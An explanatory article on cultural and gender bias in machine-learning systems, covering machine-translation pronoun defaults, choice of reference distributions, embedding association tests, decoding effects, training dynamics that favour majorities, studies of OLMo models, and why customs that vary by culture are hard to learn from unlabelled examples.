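# Cultural and gender bias in machine learning, and whether cultural knowledge can be built in

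## What do cultural bias and gender bias mean in a system that learns from examples?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program derives a system's behaviour from large collections of examples, such as texts, translations or labelled photographs. These collections are uneven because some people write more than others, and writers describe some people more often than others. Gender bias in such a system is a systematic skew in how its output depicts or treats women and men. Cultural bias is a skew towards the customs, values or knowledge of some populations at the expense of others.

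Machine translation gives a simple example of gender bias. Hungarian uses one third-person singular pronoun, *ő*, for both women and men. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) recorded Google Translate turning "ő egy orvos" into "he is a doctor" and "ő egy bébiszitter" into "she is a babysitter". *Gender Bias In AI* (2022), a blog post by the technology company Celfocus, reports that some systems turned "Ő egy orvos. Ő egy nővér" into "He's a doctor. She's a nurse." The nurse example is weaker evidence of bias, since *nővér* also means "sister" and contains *nő*, "woman". The Hungarian words for "doctor" and "babysitter" have no such link to gender.

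These outputs are historical. Google (2018) acknowledged the same doctor-and-nurse pattern in translations from Turkish and began to show both feminine and masculine versions. By 2020 the option covered Hungarian into English, though only for single sentences. Later tests still found the bias. Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, entered fifty traditionally male occupations into Google Translate's Hungarian–Spanish service. It returned masculine forms for forty-nine, including doctor; the exception was fashion designer. Basque, like Hungarian, has no grammatical gender. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found that all fifteen systems they tested on Basque, including GPT-5, favoured masculine forms for occupations in Spanish or French.

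### Learning from examples

The English sentence needs a pronoun that the Hungarian one does not specify, so the system supplies whichever pronoun its training has made likely. Training means adjusting the system's internal numbers, its parameters, until its average error on a collection of examples is small. Let example *i* consist of an input *x* and a wanted output *y*, and let *f* be the system with parameters *θ*. A loss function *ℓ* gives a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training looks for the *θ* that makes the average over all *N* examples as small as possible:

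$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the wanted output is the next word (or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose a hundred otherwise identical passages about a doctor continue with "he" eighty times and "she" twenty times. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8. That figure comes only from the passages, whether or not the ratio is true of doctors or fair to them. A translator that always prints the more likely pronoun will print "he" every time.

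Developers train a language model in stages, on different material each time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. What comes out can continue a document but is poor at following a request, and post-training, the collective name for the later stages, makes it follow instructions and preferences. OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, follow it through three post-training steps:

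- supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.1 million pairs of an instruction and a response;
- direct preference optimisation, on pairs of answers of which one counts as the better;
- reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, where training raises an average reward instead of lowering an average loss.

Fine-tuning, in the general sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People who didn't build the model can also fine-tune it if they have its parameters.

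### Harm through portrayal and harm through allocation

Researchers separate representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays a group, from allocative harm, which lies in who gets resources and opportunities. They make this distinction because a sentence such as "he is a doctor" does not by itself deny anyone a job. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) illustrates both harms with a system that associates leadership with men. The association makes women in senior posts invisible in text or pictures, and it can contribute to unfair hiring in software that screens job applicants.

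Cultural bias can do harm through how a system portrays a culture or through how poorly it works for some people. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson of Google Research, describes an image generator that draws a mosque when asked for a symbol of Islam, reducing a political, historical and artistic tradition to a building. The paper also describes pedestrian detectors, developed on Western streets, that may fail in cities of the Global South where people cross the road by different rules. Missing a pedestrian does far more damage than drawing a clichéd picture. Another of its examples is virtual assistants that work badly for speakers of some dialects.

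Scholars draw the boundary between poor service and allocation in different places. *Back to the Communities* (2025) follows a taxonomy that keeps the two apart, while *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's better performance for certain groups as allocation bias. The label matters little, since in both cases some people get less of something useful.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) distinguish what a system does with words from the effect those words have in the world, and they locate the harm in the effect. A count of pronouns measures only what the system does. Finding out whether a schoolgirl who keeps reading "he is a doctor" lowers her ambitions requires evidence about readers.

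### Bias compared with what?

A count of a system's behaviour can show bias only if somebody has stated what the count should be. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation and make up 30% of the people the training text mentions in it. A system trained on that text then writes fiction in which 35% of the characters in that occupation are women.

| Reference distribution | Share of women in it | The system's 35% by comparison |
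|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 15 points too low |
| Labour statistics | 20% | 15 points too high |
| Training text | 30% | 5 points higher than the text |

A skew is a systematic difference between a system's output and a reference distribution that the researcher chooses and states. Without that reference, "biased against women" and "biased in favour of women" describe this system equally well.

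The choice of reference also determines whether the system has enlarged the skew it learned, which is called bias amplification. Women's share is 20 points below parity in the text and 15 points below in the output, so the skew has shrunk by that measure. But compared with labour statistics, the share is 10 points too high in the text and 15 in the output, so the skew has grown. A single score can hide these differences. Thaler and colleagues use the total variation distance between the observed and reference distributions, averaged over occupations. With two genders, the distance for one occupation is the absolute difference in women's share, so the hypothetical system scores 0.15 against both references, although its output is below parity and above the labour-market share.

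Real models are in the same position. Before any post-training, OLMo 3 gave women a higher share than US labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations Gadhia and colleagues checked. Yet most of the fifteen occupations they studied closely appear mainly with men in the text for its supervised fine-tuning. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, tested Llama and Qwen chat models against both standards and found no bias relative to a 50–50 split but notable bias relative to the US workforce.

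Researchers disagree about what bias should be measured against. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of the jobs that language models recommend, measures distance from perfect equality. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, assume that a translation tool should show no more inequality than exists in society. Farkas and Németh also reject 50–50 as a benchmark, because most occupations do not split that way. Shrestha and Srinivasan say that the right benchmark depends on the application, and that a health chatbot, for example, should reflect real differences between the sexes in disease risk. Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning*, a Stanford case study, asks whether data should represent the world as it is or a world we aspire to, and who should decide.

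"The world as it is" can refer to several distributions, and a translator's error rate depends on which one is used. Farkas and Németh ran 742 Hungarian occupations through Google Translate in April 2020. The pronoun was wrong for 35% of them when compared with the Hungarian census and 44% when compared with US statistics. They also asked a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine a hundred of the occupations seemed. Judged by those opinions, 20% of the pronouns were wrong, compared with 30% judged by the Hungarian statistics. The translations matched people's opinions of jobs more closely than they matched who does them, which is roughly what one would expect of a system that learns from things people wrote.

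A translator that gives one pronoun per occupation cannot match a mixed workforce, so "wrong" needs a definition. If an occupation is 60% female, the best such a translator can do is "she", which misdescribes 40% of the workers, while "he" misdescribes 60%. Farkas and Németh score the excess relative to the unavoidable error, so "he" scores (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5. This is a fairer way to grade software than a raw comparison, but oddly, a translator with a perfect score calls every member of that occupation "she". Labour statistics can show whether a thousand sentences resemble the workforce, but not the gender of the person a particular *ő* refers to. For a single sentence, two versions or a neutral wording would be more accurate than any statistically justified guess. A system that invents characters does not have these options, so somebody has to choose a reference to compare its output with.

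### Turning culture into something measurable

Researchers studying gender bias can use census data, though this limits them to the census's two gender categories. No comparable table exists for culture, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for it.

Country is a common proxy for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality. It is convenient because many surveys and statistics are national, but it leaves out ethnic, religious and regional differences within a country and diasporas outside it. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) describes an even broader category in the test set SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

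Language is an even cruder proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, with different clinical norms and beliefs about illness. Researchers keep using language because every question is written in one, while few questions include the asker's country, clinic or religion.

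Survey answers are the closest cultural equivalent to the reference distribution used for gender. Researchers take a population's answers to questions about, say, family or religion, and measure a system's cultural alignment by how closely it reproduces the spread of those answers. This measure leaves out everything the questionnaire did not ask, as well as differences between what people tell an interviewer and what they do. A system could match a country's answers on the importance of family and still give tactless advice about a wedding there.

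Finally, shared knowledge covers what members of a group take for granted. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 375 papers, gives the rules of a kosher diet as an example. A tester can ask a system directly which foods are forbidden, or ask for a kosher recipe and check whether it includes pork. The review lists cultural knowledge and survey-based alignment as two of nine separate capabilities, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

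Zhou and colleagues raise a sharper objection to cultural knowledge mined from online discussion. They argue that a system can learn only stereotypes from statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted", which record what people say about a group. Their example is the American Midwest, where people call fizzy drinks "pop". Using the word is a sign of where a speaker comes from, but outsiders also know that Midwesterners say it. The objection is a serious one for web text in which one group describes another. It does not extend to all written cultural knowledge, since people who keep kosher have written down its rules themselves.

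*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", which seems about right. Anyone who claims cultural bias has to name the proxy as well as the reference, or nobody can check the claim.

### Learned and hand-written knowledge

Translation software did not always learn from examples. In Prates and colleagues' short history, the Georgetown–IBM experiment of the 1950s translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and later systems drew on Noam Chomsky's generative linguistics, which describes a language through explicit rules. Disillusionment followed a critical report in 1966. Statistical methods surged in the 1980s, and Google Translate later moved to neural networks.

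A linguist who writes rules for translating Hungarian into English must write one for *ő*, which can mean "he" or "she". The linguist may well choose "he", but a colleague can find that rule, dispute it and change it. A neural translator has no such rule, because its preference for "he" is spread across a great many parameters, none of which stands for doctors or for men.

Chomsky had a different objection to the shift towards statistical methods. He said that someone could do physics by filming the leaves outside a window and analysing the tapes, and would predict better than any physicist, but that science had never counted this as success. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied that Newton's law of gravitation is also a trained model, since its constant *G* comes from measurements. Norvig is right, but he leaves out a difference that matters for bias. Only one number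 in Newton's formula is fitted, and people wrote the rest in a form that anyone can read.

Learning from examples alone, with no statements about the subject from people, can be called knowledge-free learning. Real systems only approach this ideal. Google Translate's first examples were transcripts from the United Nations and the European Parliament, so someone had judged the speech of diplomats and legislators an adequate sample of language. People make similar decisions about labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that developers' cultural norms enter a system through the label categories and objectives they choose.

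Built-in knowledge, by contrast, means facts, norms or rules that people deliberately put into a system through training, a prompt or a separate store. It can be part of the loss function. When Shrestha and Srinivasan fine-tuned their models, the loss measured the distance from a distribution they had fixed in advance, 50–50 in one version and US labour statistics in the other. A critic can see that choice in the formula and dispute it. In ordinary pretraining, developers make the equivalent choice through the documents they happen to collect.

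## How do skews in the training examples reach the system's output?

Writers put some words together more often than others. Training turns those frequencies into numbers inside the system, and a separate procedure turns the numbers back into words. A skew in the text can shrink or grow at any of these steps.

### Word counts and word vectors

A program can count how often "nurse" appears near "she" and near "he" in a large body of text. Word vectors, or embeddings, condense such counts. Each word gets a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "executive" appears mostly in sentences with men's names, its vector ends up near the vectors for those names without anyone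 programming the association.

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a way of measuring this, the Word Embedding Association Test. Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's biases from response times. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, the newer test uses similarities between vectors in place of response times. Each of its ten versions compares two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, with two sets of attribute words, such as words for career and for family. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) sets out the calculation. The score *s* of a target word *w* is its average cosine with the words in one attribute set, *A*, minus its average cosine with the words in the other, *B*:

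$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word lies closer to *A*. The effect size then compares the two target sets, *X* and *Y*:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

Suppose two men's names score 0.12 and 0.08, which puts them nearer to career words, and two women's names score −0.08 and −0.12. The means differ by 0.20 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.102, so *d* is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves *d* unchanged. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of names separate cleanly, which can happen even when the differences in cosine are very small. To judge significance, the researcher regroups the names into every possible pair of equal-sized sets and counts how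 often the regrouped sets differ by more than the real ones.

*The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recounts that Caliskan and her co-authors found career words nearer to male names and family words nearer to female ones. They also used vectors trained on 840 billion words to compare the distance between women's names and occupation words with US labour statistics. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), they showed that text contains both cultural stereotypes and facts about the world. The vectors do not distinguish between the two, because "most nurses are women" and "nursing is women's work" both bring "nurse" closer to "she".

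*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) warns that the test systematically overestimates bias, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019. Thaler and colleagues add that measurements of a system's internal vectors may correlate poorly with its behaviour in use, which is also a problem for attempts to remove a gender direction from the vectors. The test also needs one fixed vector per word, but current language models compute a new one from the surrounding text each time. Researchers can still feed such a model single words and run the test on the results, but most recent studies count what appears in the text the models write.

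### From a probability to a word

Suppose 70% of the sentences about doctors in a training text say "he" and 30% say "she", and a language model learns these proportions exactly. The model assigns each possible next word a probability, and a decoding procedure uses these to choose one. If the procedure samples words according to their probabilities, about 70% of the doctors in the output are men, as in the training text. If it always picks the most likely word, all of them are men, so the decoding procedure alone has increased the skew by 30 percentage points.

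Most chat systems work between these extremes. A setting called temperature, *τ*, raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so they add up to one. Low temperatures favour words that were already likely.

| Decoding | Share of "he" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 70% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

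Another common setting keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches, say, 90%. If "he" has a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, this changes nothing, but at 92% and 8% the system never produces "she".

Sharpening of this kind works in both directions. An occupation with 70% "she" in the text becomes more female by the same amount, and one with an even split stays even. OLMo 3 seems to behave this way. Gadhia and colleagues generated stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and a rise of one standard deviation in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. Their sample leans towards occupations for which the base model generates mostly women, so sharpening would produce more women at lower temperatures.

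### Why training fits the majority first

Real models do not learn every proportion exactly, and their errors tend to fall on whatever is rare. The average loss shows why. With *n* examples, some from a majority group and some from a minority group, it splits into two sums:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{majority}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)}_{L_1(\theta)}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{minority}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)}_{L_0(\theta)}$$

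If the minority makes up 3% of the examples, training will make a change to the parameters that lowers the loss on each majority example by 0.1 and raises it on each minority example by 2. This change still lowers the average loss, because 0.97 × 0.1 is more than 0.03 × 2.

Developers usually train by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write that direction as a weighted sum of the directions that would suit each group, with each group's share of the examples as its weight:

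$$\nabla L=\frac{n_1}{n}\nabla R_1+\frac{n_0}{n}\nabla R_0$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the average losses within the majority and the minority. A group's influence on the parameters also depends on how poorly the system performs on it. At the start, the system performs poorly on both groups, so the majority's larger weight gives it more influence. Once the system fits the majority, the majority's influence fades, and most of the remaining influence comes from the minority, though it is still weak.

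Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. They call such a point of *L*₁ alone a stereotypical predictor, since it ignores the minority, and such a point of the full loss *L* a representative predictor. Under their assumptions the two kinds of point come in pairs, and the distance within a pair, the stereotype gap, has an upper bound:

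$$\|\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta\|\le\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

In this formula, *τ* limits the minority's influence: neither the gradient nor the curvature of *L*₀, the minority's loss, may exceed it anywhere in the region under study. *δ* is the minimum curvature of the majority's loss wherever the gradient of that loss is small. When the majority's loss curves steeply around its minimum, a weak pull from the minority's loss can hardly move that minimum.

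The assumptions are fairly strong:

- Both losses are twice differentiable, and their curvature changes gradually.
- The majority's loss has no flat stretches near the points where its gradient vanishes.
- The ceiling *τ* is small, below *δ*/8 among other limits.
- The stopping points lie well inside the region.

Bachoc and colleagues argue that the condition on flat stretches is mild, because adding a small penalty on large parameters almost always satisfies it. But the networks in their experiments do not meet all the conditions, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The standard ResNet design, for instance, uses a function with a kink, so its loss is not twice differentiable everywhere.

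A one-parameter example from the paper illustrates the bound. Let the majority's loss be *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's *ε*(*x* − *c*)²/2, which is lowest at *c*. The total is lowest at *εc*/(1 + *ε*). With *ε* = 0.01, that is about a hundredth of the way from the majority's optimum to the minority's. More training cannot help this minority, because no single value of *x* is best for both groups. A network with millions of parameters can treat the groups differently, and a small change in those parameters may then greatly affect the minority.

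According to the theory, a training step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss over most of the parameter space. The exceptions all lie within 2*τ*/*δ* of points where the majority's gradient is zero. A network with random starting values therefore almost certainly begins by learning the majority's pattern. The minority's loss may also fall during this phase, but it isn't guaranteed to.

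In their main experiment, Bachoc and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, and two classes of photographs, with the minority class making up about 3% of the data. They trained the network on the majority class alone, then on all the data until it had practically stopped approaching the representative predictor. This took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the training examples) over 30 runs. The parameters had moved by only 0.6% of their overall size.

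The 469 epochs overstate the training a fair model usually needs, because the network started from a deliberately bad position. In a related comparison, the same architecture with a random start needed 100 epochs to exceed 99% accuracy overall and 140 to exceed 99% on the minority. From the bad start, it needed 600. A realistic figure here is therefore about 40% more training, which a developer who watches only overall accuracy would not know to add.

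Bachoc and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to gender bias, in which a network learned to predict from US census records whether a person has a high income. High-earning women made up 3% of the training set, so labelling every woman a low earner would lower accuracy by only three percentage points. After the network reached 90% accuracy overall, it needed 416% more training to reach 90% on high-earning women. However, the researchers mostly measure accuracy on the training examples, so the network may have caught up partly by memorising individual cases.

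### Training time, model size and amount of data

Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks. Other work on amplification supports this only in part, mainly because it measures something else.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias they could control. They gave photographs a yes-or-no label and inverted the colours of a larger share of the "no" images. At one setting they inverted 20% of the "yes" images and 80% of the "no" images, so inversion predicted the label but was unrelated to the content. Their measure compares how often the network gives each label to each group with the true rate. If 80% of the inverted images are "no" and the network labels 86% of them "no", the skew has grown by six percentage points for that combination of group and label. The full measure averages over all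 combinations.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the network relied on inversion because it was easier to recognise than the content. It declined as accuracy improved, then rose slowly again late in training. Hall and colleagues then swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to predict inversion and the content was the misleading cue. This time, the skew in the network's predictions was smaller than in the data early in training. They confirmed the pattern by blending pairs of images in varying proportions, and found amplification when the group was easier to see than the class. A translation system may take a similar shortcut, since the word "doctor" is easier to use than a clue to the doctor's gender three sentences earlier, but Hall and colleagues tested only images with two classes and two groups.

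Amplification also varied with the amount of training data, and was lower for very small and very large training sets than for those in between. More data lets a network model the true proportions better. With very small sets, Hall and colleagues suspect that the network learns chance patterns in the sample and not the skew it would otherwise amplify. A low amplification score can therefore be a sign of a poor model.

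Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, ask whether training one model on two groups makes the gap between them wider than training a separate model for each. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the errors on new examples from the two groups, *f* is the shared model, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the separate ones, their measure is

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}R_2(f)-\mathbb{E}R_1(f)\big|}{\big|\mathbb{E}R_2(f_2)-\mathbb{E}R_1(f_1)\big|}$$

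A value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. They derive the value for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and use random projections of the data to imitate neural networks of different sizes. In this setting, a shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading cues. A shared model can also reduce bias. In one experiment, they trained a network on red and green handwritten digits after falsifying 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. The shared network had similar error rates on both colours, while the error rates of separate networks differed much more, presumably because the shared network also learned to read green digits from the cleaner red examples.

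| Study | What it measures | Effect of longer training | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachoc and colleagues | Extra training until the minority reaches the accuracy already reached overall | Minority catches up | Less extra training |
| Hall and colleagues | Rate of predicted labels in each group compared with the true rate | Mostly lower amplification, with small late rises | Lower at first, then higher |
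| Subramonian and colleagues | Error gap of a shared model divided by the gap of separate models | Higher with more parameters than examples, generally lower with fewer | Often higher when there are at least as many features as examples |

These results are compatible, because a large network can eventually get all its minority training examples right and still make more mistakes on new people from that minority. Training longer is sensible if the network has not yet learned the minority's pattern, but may be a mistake once it has begun to memorise its training examples. The theory of Subramonian and colleagues assumes normally distributed data and a linear model, so it cannot be used to predict where a given language model crosses from one condition to the other.

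Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to score eighth-graders' short answers in the California Science Test. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. Human graders already gave the top score to a smaller share of English learners than of other pupils. The trained model amplified this gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap.

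Wang and colleagues cut the training data to 1%, roughly 1,400 answers per question, to imitate a smaller test. English learners may miss top scores they deserve more often than other pupils do, and other pupils may get undeserved ones more often. The sum of these two differences is the amount by which the model widens the gap in top scores between the groups. The effect is modest, but it hurts pupils who know the science and express it in wording that was rare in the training data.

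### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

To check for amplification in a language model, researchers need its training text, which most developers do not publish. Thaler and colleagues therefore chose OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 3. OLMo 7B was pretrained on Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One study sampled 100,000 documents from the Dolma training corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared mostly with female words, and homemaker had the highest share of female words at 84.8%. The researchers then had three versions of a language model write about each occupation. The base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the two post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person in the job. With 23 prompts,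 four decoding settings and 50 responses for each combination, the three versions produced over three million texts.

| | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | – | 0.25 |
| Base model | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.5 points higher | 0.21 |
| After preference training as well | 27.1 points higher | 0.25 |

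Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its training text. In their figures for 22 sectors of work, women's share was lower in the model's output than in the text in every sector except cleaning, where it was 2.7 points higher. It fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, 12.6 among healthcare practitioners and 5.6 in personal care. Personal care is associated more with women in Dolma, and the fall there brought the output closer to equal shares than the text. The base model therefore increased the under-representation of women but did not exaggerate every stereotype in the text.

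Sharpening by decoding would make mostly female jobs more female, which does not match this pattern. Decoding settings and prompt type together also explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. However, Thaler and colleagues did not include a setting that always picks the most likely word, which is where decoding matters most.

Some of the 8.5 points may come from a difference in counting methods. The Dolma figures come from counting gendered words sentence by sentence, while the output figures come from classifying whole texts and discarding any that contain both male and female words. If a text mentions two people and each is independently a man with probability 0.7, then 49% of texts are all male and 9% all female, so men make up 84% of the texts that remain. A filter like this can enlarge a skew by itself, but it would also push mostly female jobs further towards women, so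 it does not explain the fall in personal care.

Post-training reversed the direction of the skew. The version with preference training is on average as far from equal shares of men and women as Dolma, but now mostly because it writes about women too often. The ranking of occupations by women's share changed less. Women's share rose by 51 percentage points in architecture and engineering, but only by 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

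The post-training data give only a partial explanation. In the supervised fine-tuning set, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the average gender imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, so it may have pushed the model towards women even though both sets of answers favour men. Thaler and colleagues suggest this as a likely contribution but did not test it.

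### OLMo 3 across its training stages

Gadhia and colleagues had the base version of OLMo 3 and the three later versions write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the narratives, the prompt stated the worker's gender. For the other half, the prompt left gender out and instructed the model to fill in missing details, and a second language model then classified the character in each story as male, female or neither. On stories whose prompt had stated the gender, its classifications matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

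Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The odds are the probability that a character is female divided by the probability that the character is not. If the base model makes half the characters in an occupation women, the share rises to about 70%, 73% and 76% after the three stages. If it makes 10% of them women, the share is about 20% after the first stage and 26% after the last. The odds are clearly higher than the base model's at every stage, but the increases from one stage to the next are less certain because the confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage and 2.14 to 4.62 for the last).

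The occupations kept their ranking, as they did with OLMo 7B. Averaged over all versions of the model, the odds that a secretary was female were about eight times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

Post-training leads the model to invent more women, but it leaves stories about women less varied than stories about men. Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content of the stories varied when the prompt stated the gender. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied and those about women only a little more, if at all. As a result, stories about women were roughly half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men, according to the regression estimates.

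The fine-tuning data again do not explain the shift. Female words outnumber male words by only 7.7% (about 2.41 million to 2.24 million), a ratio of 1.08, which is far below 2.31. The sentences that mention occupations mostly associate those occupations with men. The comparison is rough, because a few thousand stories about invented characters could influence how a model invents characters more than millions of pronouns elsewhere, and a total word count would not show this.

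### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Women were under-represented in OLMo 7B and over-represented in OLMo 3, but post-training raised women's share in both model families. The studies' results differ for the base models, partly because they use different references. Thaler and colleagues measure amplification against the training text. Gadhia and colleagues compare their stories with US labour statistics and did not examine the pretraining text, so their results don't show whether the base version of OLMo 3 amplified anything.

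The two models still differ, because women's share in the base OLMo 7B is also below the US labour statistics, while in the base OLMo 3 it is above them for nearly all the occupations checked. The reason may be that the newer model learned from different text, but the prompts may matter just as much. OLMo 7B had to supply the next few words after openings such as "The plumber went to", while OLMo 3 had to write a life story from a prompt that mentions gender as a detail to invent. The counting methods also differ. Among the OLMo 3 stories with a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person without gendered pronouns, and a count based on gendered words would miss many such texts. Separating these explanations would require running both models on the same prompts and counting the results in the same way.

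Neither study can establish what caused the skews. Both compare counts in a text with counts in an output, and the documents that mention few female mechanics also differ from other documents in many other ways. Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned versions also mixes the effect of training with the effect of a new prompt. A base model cannot follow instructions, so in both studies it received an opening to complete, while the later versions received a request. The later versions of OLMo 3 all had the same prompt, so comparisons among them avoid this problem, but the differences among them are also the least certain.

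Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of what causes a bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a saved copy of a partly trained model, changed selected documents in the next portion of its training text, and repeated the training. Any difference from the original model then came from the edit. To study gender bias, they tested coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models do this better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention the target professions, and after retraining the bias was smaller. Biderman and colleagues had used a similar intervention in 2023.

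This is causal evidence that pronouns near job titles contribute to the bias. They are not its only source, and Nadkarni and colleagues stress that their methods for selecting relevant documents do not fully account for a model's biases. They studied only pretraining but note that the procedure would suit later stages of training. For OLMo 3, this would mean swapping the pronouns in the fine-tuning examples and training again on the altered examples. If the odds of a female character still more than doubled, the balance of pronouns in those examples could not be the cause.

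## Why does learning from examples alone struggle when cultures differ?

Developers can reduce a pronoun skew by changing the examples, as researchers did when they swapped pronouns near job titles and retrained the model. Errors about customs are harder to correct this way, because the same act can be polite in one place and rude in another. Even if the examples cover both places equally, the model still has to identify which place a question is about. This is difficult to learn from examples for four reasons: most examples don't record which culture they come from, some cultures have few examples, people don't write down many of their customs, and outsiders wrote much of what is recorded.

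### Examples that do not record their culture

Imagine 1,000 descriptions of a dinner guest who finishes everything on the plate. In one culture this is polite, and 900 of the descriptions come from there with the label "polite". In another it is rude, because it suggests that the host served too little, and the remaining 100 have the label "rude". The wording is the same in all of them, with no sign of where the dinner took place. If a model answers "polite" with probability *p*, its average log loss is

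$$L(p)=-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at *p* = 0.9, so the model minimizes its average loss by answering "polite" with probability 0.9 in every case. Its loss is 0.105 on the majority's examples, 2.303 on the minority's and 0.325 on average. If it always outputs the more likely word, it gives the wrong answer for every such guest in the smaller culture.

When a model does poorly on a minority only because training fits the majority first, longer training or a larger network may help. Neither helps here, because the same input has a different correct answer in each culture. Adding a million descriptions in the same proportions would leave the best-fitting prediction at 0.9. Equal numbers from both cultures would move it to 0.5, which treats the cultures alike but doesn't help a guest in either one.

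| What the model has to go on | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the culture | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| No sign of the culture, equal numbers in training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A cue that is right 90% of the time | 0.080 | 1.065 | 0.179 |
| The culture itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model might use the guest's surname as a cue, but this is of limited help to the minority. The surname suggests the smaller culture at 90 of that culture's 100 dinners, but also at 90 of the larger culture's 900. When the model sees such a surname, the dinner is equally likely to belong to either culture.

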